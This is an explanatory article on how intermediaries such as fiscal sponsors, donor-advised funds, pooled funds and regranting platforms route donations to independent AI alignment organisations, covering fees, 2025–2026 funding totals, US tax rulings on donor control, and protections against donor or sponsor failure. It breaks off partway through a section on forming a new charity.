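# Pass-through funding for independent AI alignment organisations

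## What a pass-through funder is and how the money moves

A pass-through funder is an organisation that receives money from donors mainly to grant it to others. In AI alignment, the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, these funders support groups and individual researchers outside the companies that build the most capable models. An independent alignment organisation is a group doing such research that no frontier AI developer owns or runs. This definition doesn't cover funding, so an independent group may still depend on grants from an AI company or from people whose wealth rises with the company's value.

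Pass-through funders are one kind of intermediary, a class that includes every organisation between donor and recipient, even charities that only keep an account for a donor or run a research team's payroll. A large organisation may need few intermediaries. For example, FAR.AI, an alignment research nonprofit, secured over $30 million of commitments in 2025, and according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its principal supporters include the established funders Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

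Timaeus, another research group, started much smaller. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, it received its initial $143,000 in August 2023 from four "regrantors", people the funding platform Manifund had given budgets of other people's money to distribute. Timaeus has also used a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, a charity that receives money for projects without charitable status and is accountable for it. Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution and shared in a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

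### Why donors go through an intermediary

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000. Its managers argue that many institutional funders mainly consider grants above a certain size, but that organisations need small grants to get started before they can receive large ones. They say a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot runs at all. They are asking for donations when they argue this, and Manifund was also raising money when it presented Timaeus as a success. Still, a foundation with a handful of programme officers seems unlikely to read thousands of applications for sums of that size.

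Legal status is a separate obstacle. Private foundations (charities that usually have a single source of money) and donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants) often insist that their grants go to public charities (US charities that draw support from the public). Private foundations and public charities both fall under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, but a researcher working alone or a team of five usually doesn't have 501(c)(3) status. Getting and keeping it would be a poor use of time for an eighteen-month project. Mondaq's *Fiscal sponsorship and donor advised funds for charitable endeavors* lists the requirements: an application that can take many months, then an annual public return, nonprofit accounting, insurance, registration in every state where the charity raises funds and, in many states, an independent audit.

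Choosing where to give also takes donors' time. Lightcone Commons, a platform that connects donors with people who assess grants, suggests that a donor set aside about 50 hours per round to choose organisations directly, or about 10 hours to work out which assessors to trust. Small donors will do neither. In 2025 the Emerging Challenges Fund, a pooled fund that Longview is now closing, took in $1.5 million from 2,171 people, an average of about $690 each.

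### One gift, step by step

A donor might want to put $1 million into alignment research through Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026. Other funders arrange the steps differently, but the gift has to go through much the same stages with any of them.

The process begins with a donor's pledge. On Lightcone Commons, donors can read every application and nearly every evaluation before they commit money, and they can attach conditions to their pledges. Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's largest donors, pledged $10 million to the first round provided that other funders matched it. A large donor can influence research at this stage without choosing any projects, because applicants know who is paying. The platform refers applicants to what Tallinn and another large donor, Dustin Moskovitz, have written about their priorities, and a sensible applicant will read it before describing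 a project.

Next the intermediary has to accept the money, and it can refuse a donor. The Astralis Foundation, a UK funder with a Swedish sister foundation, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Acceptance also determines whether earmarking, a donor's instruction that a gift go to a named recipient, has any legal force. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, or ARM Fund, treats a gift made directly to its host charity as restricted to the fund. But if the gift is made through the donation site Every.org, the site must pass the money to the host charity unrestricted, whatever the donor designated, as ARM Fund's *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* explains. The host may well honour the donor's wish anyway, but the donor can't enforce it.

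Most of the influence over research comes from choosing what to fund. On Lightcone Commons, each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, up to the point where the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Donors make similar rankings, which can include evaluators as well as projects, so a donor can delegate everything, delegate half or pick each recipient personally. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor brings $3 million to the round and wants a project to receive up to $100,000 in total, while another brings $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. The first donor pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 overall. If anyone changes a budget or ranking, everyone else may respond,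 and the round closes only when all of them approve their final allocations.

Due diligence comes after that, although some of it happens earlier. The evaluator records the recipient's legal form and checks for fraud, and the charity that will send the money does the final checks. Whoever does the final checks can stop a grant. Lightcone Commons gives no funder or evaluator a veto over other people's grants, but it can refuse any grant that would go through its own legal entities. This power can matter a good deal. Manifund reports that the company that administers the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants conceded in September 2026 that it had not facilitated some applications the fund's evaluators had recommended.

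A host charity can also influence which grants are made without refusing any. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund says that legal and reputational risks to its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, came to limit which grants the manager would consider. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy caused the most trouble. The manager thought this was a reasonable trade-off for the host. A list of rejected applications would therefore understate the host's influence, because some ideas were never considered.

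The grant agreement then specifies what the money is for. A research group with a general support grant can drop a failing line of work and start another, but if the grant is for one project, the funder has grounds to object. If the recipient is an individual, Lightcone Commons decides whether the work counts as charitable and, if it does, provides fiscal sponsorship. For-profit recipients sign a contract with the platform's limited liability company. Charity law adds further limits. Ashgro's *FAQs* state that the projects it sponsors cannot support candidates for office and can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation. The limit on lobbying matters to a group that wants its findings written into law, but barely affects a mathematician working on alignment theory.

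Donors on Lightcone Commons have two months to send the money after they lock in their allocations, and the platform bars those who fail to. They can pay through the platform's charity, its company, a donor-advised fund or their own bank account. For projects that can't wait for a round, a donor can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person pays a project $10,000 now, the first $10,000 allocated to the project in the next round refills the budget instead. Donors can still change their minds until the money arrives. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth over public statements it found objectionable, and its donors did not pay the remainder, according to Manifund. He had already received a fast grant.

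The last step is reporting, which gives influence to whoever decides on the next grant. A researcher who expects to apply again has reason to produce work that this person will recognise as results. Intermediaries also report to the public, but unevenly. The Long-Term Future Fund's last narrative account of its grants covered the period to March 2024, over two years before the fund closed.

### Who chooses and who holds the money

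Intermediaries differ in who chooses the recipient and who legally holds the money until it reaches them. When a US charity holds the money, it must keep real discretion and control over the grant, so "chooses" in the middle column often means that someone recommends a recipient and the charity usually agrees.

| Form | Who chooses the recipient | Who legally holds the money |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal sponsor, comprehensive (Model A) | The donor, from among projects the sponsor has agreed to host | The sponsor, until the project spends it |
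| Fiscal sponsor, pre-approved grant relationship (Model C) | The donor, from among projects the sponsor has approved | The sponsor, until it makes a grant to the project |
| Donor-advised fund | The donor | The charity that runs the account |
| Pooled grant fund | The fund's managers | The charity that houses the fund |
| Regranting programme | An individual regrantor | The charity that runs the programme |
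| Grant administrator | The body that owns the programme, or its reviewers | The administrator or the programme's owner, depending on their contract |

The two kinds of fiscal sponsorship look alike to a donor but differ greatly for the researchers. Under Model A the project has no legal existence apart from the sponsor. Its staff are the sponsor's employees or contractors, and the sponsor handles any work visas and has final control over the project's assets and debts, as *How to accelerate your new EA organization* describes. A disagreement over research is therefore legally one between an employee and an employer. Some sponsors watch a project's activities closely and restrict what it may buy, while others leave daily decisions alone, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). Under Model C the project is a separate body, and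 the sponsor receives donations earmarked for it and passes them on as grants. Educopia offers both models, according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship*.

The US tax authority, the IRS, defines a donor-advised fund as an account that a 501(c)(3) organisation maintains and operates. Once the donor has contributed, the organisation has legal control of the money, and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising on grants and investments. The advantage for the donor is being able to take the tax deduction in the year of the contribution and choose recipients later. But according to Mondaq, an account's terms may prohibit lobbying or grants to foreign entities, and either ban could rule out an alignment group that the donor had planned to support.

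In both pooled funds and regranting programmes, someone other than the donor chooses the grants, and the line between the two isn't sharp. A team usually runs a pooled fund, but one person, Tyler John, manages Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund*, whose five areas include alignment science. Its donors rely on one person's judgement, much as a regrantor's donors do. Manifund's regrantors each have a budget of $100,000 or more and make grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Lightcone Commons doesn't fit in a single row, because its donors can choose for themselves, defer to evaluators or do some of each, and can pay from wherever they like.

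The grant administrator is the least visible of these bodies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund for independent safety research with money from those companies and several philanthropies, and had the Meridian Institute administer the grants. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly ever since, as Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* records. The closure removed whatever distance Meridian had put between the companies and the researchers, without anyone having to decide to remove it.

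### What the intermediaries charge

Most intermediaries pay for their work by keeping a share of the money, and these shares add up when a donation passes through more than one of them. Suppose a donor puts $1,000,000 into a donor-advised fund that charges 1%, then recommends the whole balance to a project whose fiscal sponsor charges 7%. The fund keeps $10,000 and passes on $990,000. The sponsor keeps 7% of that, or $69,300, and the project has $920,700 to spend. If the fund charges its 1% every year and the donor takes two years to decide, the project gets about $911,500, ignoring investment returns.

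How much a project can spend also depends on what the percentage applies to. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* quotes about 7% of what a project spends, whereas most sponsors quote a share of what it receives. If the $990,000 has to cover both the spending and a 7% charge on top, the project can spend $990,000 ÷ 1.07, or about $925,200. Lightcone Commons also adds its charge on top of the grant, with 3% for the platform, 2% for evaluators, and lower rates for large donors. If the money passes through Lightcone Commons between the donor-advised fund and the 7% sponsor of the first example, the project is left with about $876,900. The three intermediaries together take about an eighth of the original million, although none charges more than 7%.

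The sponsors that serve AI safety projects are not expensive compared with other fiscal sponsors. Ashgro, which mostly offers Model A sponsorship, lists a fee of 5% to 10% of a project's revenue, depending on the project's size, its staff and how complicated its purposes are. Northeastern University School of Law says fiscal sponsors typically charge 5% to 15% of revenue. Educopia, a sponsor outside AI safety, charges projects that joined after June 2026 15% under Model A and 10% under Model C. A team funded by two or three large grants probably costs less to administer than one with thousands of small donors, which may explain some of the gap.

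Convergence Analysis charges a low fee of 7%, but it hosts only projects that spend at least $100,000 a year. The minimum makes sense because a project of that size pays $7,000 in fees, which has to cover payroll, tax filings and bookkeeping. A single researcher on a $40,000 grant would have to look elsewhere, perhaps to Ashgro, which lists independent researchers with a grant among its likely clients.

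Under Model A, the project's money already belongs to the sponsor, so the "fee" is, strictly speaking, a charge the sponsor makes against its own restricted fund, as Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* points out. A project that objects to the charge is in a weaker position than a customer, who can withhold payment.

The ARM Fund promises to grant 100% of each donation, less any charge from the payment processor, and raises money separately for its overheads, including its grantmakers' wages. The promise matters to the individual donor, but other donors still pay the overheads. If running the fund cost $50,000 for every $1 million granted (an invented figure), donors as a group would spend $1.05 million to deliver $1 million, the same ratio as on Lightcone Commons, which adds 5% on top. The promise also doesn't cover fiscal sponsors' fees. If a recipient has a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor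 still takes its percentage of the grant.

### How much money moves

The fullest recent count is Manifund's table, last updated on 1 November 2026. It covers AI safety as a whole, including policy work and training, so alignment research receives only part of these sums. Many of the figures are estimates, and the right-hand column gives the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
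|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its allocation to catastrophic risks, not all of them from AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from over $130m of grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its planned maximum across all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | A plan in a job posting |
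| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Expected payments from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | close to $0 | $11m | Grants to 1 November, scaled up to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | A pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
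| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations to 1 November, scaled up to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Roughly what its predecessor had left |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some dollars twice, so they need a caveat when quoted. For instance, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, and money from the Long-Term Future Fund went into the first Lightcone Commons round. Manifund thinks the overlap has little effect on the overall picture, which seems right given the size of the top row, but it can make a large difference to a small fund's figure.

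The forecasts are less reliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund's table lists $40 million in 2026, while its database, Trace, lists $25 million.

Trace, a grants database, is the other main source for the field. *Announcing Trace* reported that it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants when it launched in August 2026. By November the total had reached $3.5 billion, mostly because the compilers had found more records. They draw on funders' published grant lists, US tax filings and recipients' disclosures, and collect most of these automatically. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund cautions that they may be wrong. Where funders publish nothing, the compilers enter their best guess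 and mark it as a guess.

Much of the money in the table never passes through a pass-through funder in the ordinary sense. Coefficient Giving mostly grants money from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Schmidt Sciences mostly grants money from another. Eight rows cover funders that mainly distribute or steer other people's money: Longview, Astralis, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Those rows total roughly $470 million for 2026, including double counting. For comparison, *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Social Impact Commons and National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, 2023) found that the US fiscal sponsors that answered its survey managed $2.6 billion for 12,184 projects of all kinds.

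The same names recur even among those eight. Tallinn and Moskovitz together supply all $63 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and both also back Lightcone Commons. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that every big funder except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. New money may come from employees of AI companies. EA Funds reports significant interest among funders in how to deploy billions of dollars from them.

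With so few funding sources, some of them tied to the companies whose systems the research examines, people who build these arrangements disagree about what keeps the research independent. Some think donors should pay into a common pool and let others choose the projects. Their main example is the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute whose backers include Anthropic and OpenAI. Manifund lets individual experts choose grants on their own judgement, in the belief that they will back good work that donors and committees would miss. Astralis takes the stricter position that an intermediary protects the research by refusing AI companies' money at the outset.

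## Why the intermediary must legally control the money, and what happens if it fails

US tax law gives the charity that holds the money the final decision on how to use it, whatever donors and grantmakers agree about who should choose projects. A donor who gives to a US charity can usually deduct the gift from taxable income. But if the charity has simply agreed to forward the gift, the IRS can treat it as a gift made directly to the final recipient. The donor generally can't deduct such a gift if the recipient is a researcher in Oxford, an unincorporated team or a start-up company. To operate lawfully, a pass-through funder must therefore be able to withhold the money from the intended recipient.

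The rule matters less when the final recipient is an established US charity, because donors can still take the deduction if their gift is treated as going directly to that charity. The rule is hardest on the small, foreign and informal groups that most need an intermediary.

### The rulings on earmarked gifts

The IRS set out the rule in *Rev. Rul. 63-252* (1963). A revenue ruling is a published statement of how the agency applies tax law to particular facts. This one concerned individuals whose gifts to a US charity ended up with a foreign charity. US law lets individuals deduct gifts only to charities created in the United States, although those charities may spend the money abroad.

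The IRS considered five arrangements and refused the deduction in three. In one, a foreign organisation set up a US charity to raise money and send it whatever remained after expenses. In another, American supporters of a foreign organisation founded a charity whose charter required it to forward contributions to that organisation at convenient intervals. In the third, an existing US charity agreed to run a fundraising campaign for a foreign organisation and told donors that their money would go there. Each charity had committed the money before receiving it, so the IRS regarded the charity as "only nominally the donee".

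The IRS allowed the deduction in the other two. In one, a US charity made grants to foreign groups from its general funds, for purposes it had reviewed and approved, and didn't raise money for any particular group. In the other, a US charity sent money to a foreign subsidiary and controlled all of its operations, so the subsidiary was little more than an administrative arm.

All five examples involve a foreign recipient, but the principle is older and applies more widely. The IRS relied partly on *Thomason v. Commissioner* (1943), in which a donor lost the deduction for gifts to a charity because he had earmarked them for one ward in its care. A donor who gives a charity $50,000 on condition that it goes to one named researcher is in much the same position.

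Read strictly, the 1963 ruling would make it hard to raise money for any specific project. The IRS relaxed it in *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966), which dealt with a charity it called X corporation. X's name suggested that it existed to help one foreign organisation, and its founders wanted to support that organisation's work by funding specific projects, such as scientific research, that X's own board had examined first. Under X's bylaws, the board reviewed every request, made applicants specify how they would use the money, required periodic accounts and could refuse any grant. X could ask the public to fund a project once the board had approved it, but the board could still withdraw its approval and spend the money on other charitable work. X refused any gift that it would have to pass to the foreign organisation whatever the board decided.

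The IRS allowed the deduction. Its test was whether the charity had "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use". A charity can therefore raise money for a named project if its board approves the project first and stays free to change its mind. Decades later, the IRS drew the same contrast between the two rulings in *INFO 2009-0026* (2009), its reply to a congresswoman's enquiry.

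Finding a donor before approaching the intermediary causes trouble in practice. Suppose an alignment team in Berlin finds a donor willing to give $200,000, then asks a US charity to pass the money on. The charity's board would have to judge the team on its merits and be prepared to spend the money on something else. If everyone involved knows that the board would never spend it elsewhere, the arrangement looks a lot like the fundraising campaign the IRS rejected in 1963.

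The intermediary must also protect its own tax exemption. In *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), the IRS considered a charity that gave some of its money to organisations without charitable status. The charity kept its exemption because it funded only specific projects that furthered its own purposes, retained control and discretion over the money, and kept records showing that the recipients had used it for charitable purposes. An intermediary that meets the same conditions can fund an unincorporated research team, or even a company. But as Nonprofit Brief's *Who Owns the Money in a Fiscally Sponsored Project?* (2026) points out, the ruling protects the intermediary's exemption, not the donor's deduction. Donors' deductions could therefore still be at risk even if the intermediary satisfies the ruling.

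### Instructions and preferences

Donors often tell charities how they would like their money used, and these rulings don't forbid it. "Pay this $50,000 to Dr Lee or return it" is a binding instruction, but "I hope you'll use this for Dr Lee's work on detecting deception in language models, if you agree that it's worth funding" is a preference. It is still a preference if the charity does what the donor hoped.

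The wording doesn't settle the matter, because a charity can call something advice and treat it as an order. *Donor Control*, by Shoemaker, Kawecki and colleagues, from the IRS's 1999 staff training material, lists the evidence officials look for under a Treasury regulation. The evidence favours the charity if its staff independently investigate whether the donor's suggestion meets the needs they consider most deserving, if it publishes guidelines on what it funds, if it also gives other money to similar causes, and if its appeals make clear that donors' advice doesn't bind it. The evidence counts against the charity if its appeals or past conduct lead donors to expect obedience, if it has no way of considering anyone else's advice, or if it has followed all its donors' advice substantially all of the time.

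That last item is awkward for AI safety funders, because a charity with careful, well-informed donors might approve nearly every suggestion on its merits and still look from outside as if it were rubber-stamping them. The regulation doesn't set a quota of refusals. The charity's best protection is probably paperwork showing who examined each project, by what criteria, and whether they did so before the money was promised. Lightcone Commons has the right to refuse grants through its own legal entities, which is the kind of right the IRS looks for.

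A donor can also exercise control by not recommending grants. Shoemaker and Brockner, in *Public Charity Classification and Private Foundation Issues*, describe several donor-advised fund charities whose applications the IRS had recently approved. The charities expected to grant at least 5% of their average assets each year. If they fell short, they would ask donors with inactive accounts for recommendations, and if a donor didn't respond, the charity could send up to 5% of that account's assets to a charity of its choice.

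Under penalties Congress added in 2006, a charity that makes a grant from a donor-advised fund to an individual owes a 20% tax on the grant, according to the IRS's *Donor-Advised Funds Guide Sheet Explanation* (2008). If the charity paid an independent researcher $50,000, it would owe $10,000, and a manager who knowingly approved the payment would owe a further 5%. The tax doesn't apply to grants to most public charities. A donor who wants to use a donor-advised fund to support a lone researcher therefore has good reason to recommend a grant to a fiscal sponsor, which can decide for itself whether to fund the researcher.

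Bloomberg Law's *Organization Control Over Donor Advised Fund Requirement Doesn't Trump Donors' Claim* explains that the donor must also obtain written acknowledgement that the charity has exclusive control over the assets. Exclusive control doesn't cancel promises the charity made to get the gift. When a couple named Fairbairn accused Fidelity Charitable, a large donor-advised fund charity, of making false promises, the control requirement was not enough to defeat their claim.

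### How the courts have judged control

The IRS first challenged this kind of fund in court in *National Foundation, Inc. v. United States* (1987), and lost. The National Foundation raised money, gave some of it to other charities and administered various projects, most of which its donors had recommended. The IRS argued that it was a commercial enterprise and a mere conduit for its donors. The court disagreed, comparing it to the United Way, which collects money for other charities. It found that the foundation refused any project that lacked a charitable purpose, a reasonable budget, adequate funding or competent staff, and any project it couldn't monitor effectively. Donors gave up all ownership of their gifts, and the foundation's standard agreement let it reject any request. An intermediary can therefore take nearly all its ideas from donors if it applies its own standards to them.

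The *Fund for Anonymous Gifts* case tested how much a fund's tax exemption depends on its written terms. Washington-area lawyer William Lehrfeld set up the fund in the early 1990s so that people could support unpopular or controversial causes in secret. Donors could attach enforceable conditions on how the trustee invested their gifts, who received the money and when. The trustee had to comply unless doing so would break IRS rules or make the fund lose its exemption. The IRS refused the exemption, and a federal district court agreed in 1997. The court distinguished the National Foundation because its donors had given without restriction.

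Lehrfeld then retroactively deleted the enforceable conditions from the fund's governing document. The IRS still refused to grant the tax exemption, arguing that the fund would keep obeying its donors regardless. In April 1999 the federal appeals court in Washington said it was "baffled by the government's apparent intransigence" and ordered the lower court to rule for the fund on the exemption.

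The victory was incomplete. Shoemaker and Brockner note that the appeals court didn't publish the decision, which limits its weight as a precedent, and that the IRS intended to keep examining donor control. The court also left open whether the fund was a public charity or a private foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Anonymous-Gift Fund Gets Final OK From IRS* (2003) reports that a judge declared it a private foundation in 2001 because it hadn't shown broad public support. A mediated settlement then gave it provisional status as a public charity until the end of 2007. Lehrfeld complained in The Chronicle's *Court Approves Exemption for Anonymous-Gift Fund* (1999) that the government was making tax policy through litigation instead of writing regulations.

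*New Dynamics Foundation v. United States* (2006) suggests that drafting the right procedures isn't always enough to establish control. On paper, each donor's account had an advisory committee of at least three people, two of whom the donor could suggest. The committee could only make recommendations, which the board had to approve. In practice, a single director normally handled requests below $25,000, according to the court's opinion, reproduced in GiftLaw's *New Dynamics Foundation v. United States*. The foundation had taken in about $2.25 million by January 1997 but claimed to have passed only $97,313 to recognised charities in its first year. The board also let accounts buy more than $150,000 of collectible coins and hold a Mexican holiday time-share. The court refused the foundation's tax exemption.

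New Dynamics is only a limited guide because its facts are so extreme. It marketed its accounts as a way to "warehouse wealth", and donors personally benefited from the spending. A donor who dictates grants to genuine alignment research and gets nothing in return is in a different position, and neither case settles exactly how much a charity can defer to that donor. The safe course is to do what the National Foundation did, which was to apply standards and reject the proposals that failed them.

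### What Models A and C do with ownership

These rules also explain why fiscal sponsorship takes the forms it does. Colvin and Petit recall in *Synopsis* that people used to call the arrangement "fiscal agency". The name was unfortunate, because an agent acts on someone else's orders, and a charity that does so with donated money is a conduit. Colvin, a lawyer, set out six lawful alternatives in a book, which he summarised for an American Bar Association meeting as *Fiscal Sponsorship: Six Ways To Do It Right* (1993). He later remarked in *Fiscal sponsorship models and how they evolved* that the IRS would probably have come up with only one on its own.

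Most sponsors use Model A, in which the project is part of the sponsor, or Model C, in which the sponsor makes grants to a separate project. The table shows the usual position under each, though the agreement can change some details.

| | Comprehensive sponsorship (Model A) | Pre-approved grant relationship (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money | The sponsor throughout | The sponsor until it makes the grant, then the project |
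| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project |
| Who holds the intellectual property | Often the sponsor during the relationship, but the agreement may differ | Normally the project |
| Who bears liability | The sponsor | The project for its own work, while the sponsor answers for its use of charitable money |
| What the project can take when it leaves | Whatever the sponsor transfers to an eligible recipient | Everything it already owns, but not automatically the money still with the sponsor |

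Model A avoids most of the earmarking problem because the project is legally part of the sponsor, so a gift naming the project stays within the sponsor. In the 1963 ruling, the charity that sent money to a subsidiary it fully controlled was in a similar position.

Under Model C the project keeps its independence, but the sponsor has to follow much the same steps as X corporation. According to Nonprofit Brief, the sponsor's board approves the project before anyone asks for money, the two sides sign a grant agreement, and the sponsor tells funders in writing that it has discretion over their gifts. New York Lawyers for the Public Interest's *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020) adds that the sponsor, not the project, should send proposals and reports to funders. If the project negotiates the grant and reports on it while the sponsor only receives the money, it is hard to argue that the sponsor controls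 the grant. A research lead who has spent months getting to know a funder may still find it artificial for the sponsor to send these documents.

Naming a project on a gift also protects the project less than researchers may expect. Nonprofit Brief, following Colvin, explains that whether a sponsor must treat money as a restricted fund (money it can spend only for a particular purpose) depends on what it has promised donors and grantors. If it has promised to restrict the money, charitable trust law and contract law stop it from using the money elsewhere. Without such a promise, listing the project separately in the sponsor's accounts does not legally restrict the money.

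A sponsor can accept a restriction of this kind and still keep discretion and control over the money. It can bind itself to spend $300,000 on a project's charitable purpose, such as research on whether AI systems conceal their capabilities, and still decide who does the work, refuse improper expenses and replace a team that isn't delivering. But it can't agree to give the money to particular people regardless of what they do with it.

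The difference has practical consequences when a team wants to leave. Suppose a Model A alignment project has $400,000 unspent, a large body of code, a set of test questions it doesn't want AI developers to train on, and a contract for computing time. Established sponsors normally let a departing project take its assets. Legally, though, the transfer is a new grant that the sponsor can choose whether to make, and the recipient must be able to accept charitable money for the same purposes. Another sponsor or the team's own charity would qualify, but a company the team had founded to sell its tests would be a much harder case. Funders may have to consent before their unspent grants move, and the computing contract has to be assigned or ended. If the agreement doesn't mention intellectual property, the team may also have to negotiate for its own code when it has the least bargaining power.

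### When the donor fails

A charity's legal control over a gift is little use if the donor's money disappears, as AI safety researchers learned when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had been financing the Future Fund, a large grantmaker that supported AI safety among other causes, partly through regrantors. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. People who had left a job or hired an assistant because they were promised a grant had to find the money elsewhere. The regrantors' budgets depended on the same donors, so even a well-chosen project could go unfunded.

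Grantees who had already received their money worried that they might have to return it. When a company goes bankrupt, the people who collect its assets for creditors can try to recover some of the payments it made beforehand. Gifts are an obvious target because the company got nothing in return that could help repay its debts. A charity can face such a demand even if it acted in good faith and spent the grant as agreed.

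Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in the UK and the US, was the legal home of several projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds. It had received FTX money and later settled with the bankruptcy estate by paying money back. Since the projects weren't separate legal entities, a claim over one project's grant was a claim against a charity that also held money for others. Under any Model A arrangement, the sponsor shields individual researchers from claims but exposes each project to claims arising from other projects' donors. Under Model C, a project that has already received its grant is largely protected from claims against other projects, but it would have to deal with claims about its own money alone.

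The rules on discretion and control didn't help with any of this, because they were written to stop donors from keeping control of money after taking a deduction for it. The intermediary has to find out for itself whether the donor had the money to give, and whether the donor will still have it when the next instalment falls due.

### When the sponsor fails

A sponsor can fail by losing its tax exemption, even if it still has money. Northeastern University School of Law warns that this can happen if a sponsor provides too little oversight and a project spends money on non-charitable purposes. Under Model A, no project has its own exemption, so every project, including a careful team of alignment researchers, could lose the ability to receive deductible gifts because of something another project did.

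The IRS revokes tax exemptions on these grounds. *Determination Letter 201520013* (2015) concerns a US charity that mainly sent money to a related organisation running schools abroad, where the IRS found missing cheques among other problems. In *Determination Letter 201922038* (2019), the IRS revoked the exemption of an organisation that had been exempt since 2003, because a more than insubstantial part of its activity served the private interests of its donors and other designated individuals. Gifts to it stopped being deductible. These letters aren't precedents, since each decides one taxpayer's case, but they show that a charity can operate for years before anyone finds out whether its controls were good enough.

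Insolvency is more damaging, because the sponsor may already have spent the projects' money. A sponsor's accounts might show $3 million held for twelve projects when its bank balance is only $1 million (the figures are invented). All twelve may be able to prove that donors restricted their gifts. Those restrictions make the $2 million shortfall a breach of duty, but they don't replace the money. According to Nonprofit Brief, neither model guarantees recovery if the sponsor becomes insolvent, even when a project has a good legal claim, because the cash may no longer exist.

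Model C offers some protection here, because a grant that has cleared belongs to the project. But money the sponsor still holds is just as exposed as under Model A. In both cases the project may struggle to enforce the restriction itself. A state attorney general can act when a sponsor misuses restricted money, but represents the public interest and can't be compelled to act by the project. The project's leader may have a claim under the sponsorship agreement, depending on state law and the agreement's terms, but a team with six weeks of salary left would be unwise to rely on either remedy.

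### Contract terms that reduce the risk

The most useful protection is to word the gift correctly, which costs almost nothing. The appeal to donors, the donor's letter and the sponsorship agreement should all state that the money is for the project's charitable purposes, and the agreement should oblige the sponsor to hold it for those purposes. All three should also state the sponsor's discretion explicitly. Adding that the sponsor "must pay the full amount" to the project's founders on request may strengthen the project's claim against the sponsor, but weaken the donor's deduction.

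The agreement should also require the sponsor to account for the project's money separately. A project with a large balance can ask for a separate bank account, regular statements and a ban on borrowing from the account to cover the sponsor's other costs. In the invented example above, a project whose $250,000 was untouched in its own account could identify its money much more easily than eleven others with claims on a common pool. A separate account doesn't fully protect against fraud or creditors, and a sponsor with a hundred small projects may reasonably refuse to open a hundred accounts. The sponsor should still be able to show each project that the cash exists. For the same reason, reading the sponsor's recent financial statements before signing is worth an afternoon.

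If the donor pays for three years in advance, the project is exposed to the sponsor's failure for three years. If the donor pays every quarter, less money sits with the sponsor, but the project depends on the donor's finances, as the Future Fund's grantees did. A team might reasonably prefer advance payment from a donor whose wealth is volatile, and instalments from a stable foundation if the sponsor's finances look weak. Under Model C, the team can ask the sponsor to pass on each instalment quickly, and the grant agreement can specify what would justify withholding or redirecting a payment, though the sponsor keeps ultimate discretion.

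An exit clause should cover notice periods, unspent money, code, data, publications and the project's name. It should also set a deadline for the sponsor to decide on a transfer, since a team that can't use its funds for six months may close before it receives them. A successor clause applies if the sponsor closes or loses its tax exemption. It can name another charity that has agreed in principle to take the project, or describe what kind of charity would qualify, so that nobody has to start looking during a crisis. The new charity will have to approve the project itself and accept the existing restrictions on the money, and some funders will have to consent, so a team leaving by choice should arrange all of this before it gives notice.

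## What must be in place before the first donation is accepted

Before accepting donations, a new funder can either form a charity and wait for the IRS to recognise it, or sign an agreement with an existing charity and raise money under that charity's tax exemption. The founders of an alignment fund also have to consider who their donors will be, because a charity with only one or two large donors may not qualify as a public charity.

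### Forming a charity

The founders first incorporate a nonprofit in a US state. The filing usually costs less than $200 and takes days or weeks. The IRS rejects applicants unless their founding document limits them to charitable purposes and commits their remaining assets to such purposes if they close. An alignment fund would normally list its purposes as scientific and educational.

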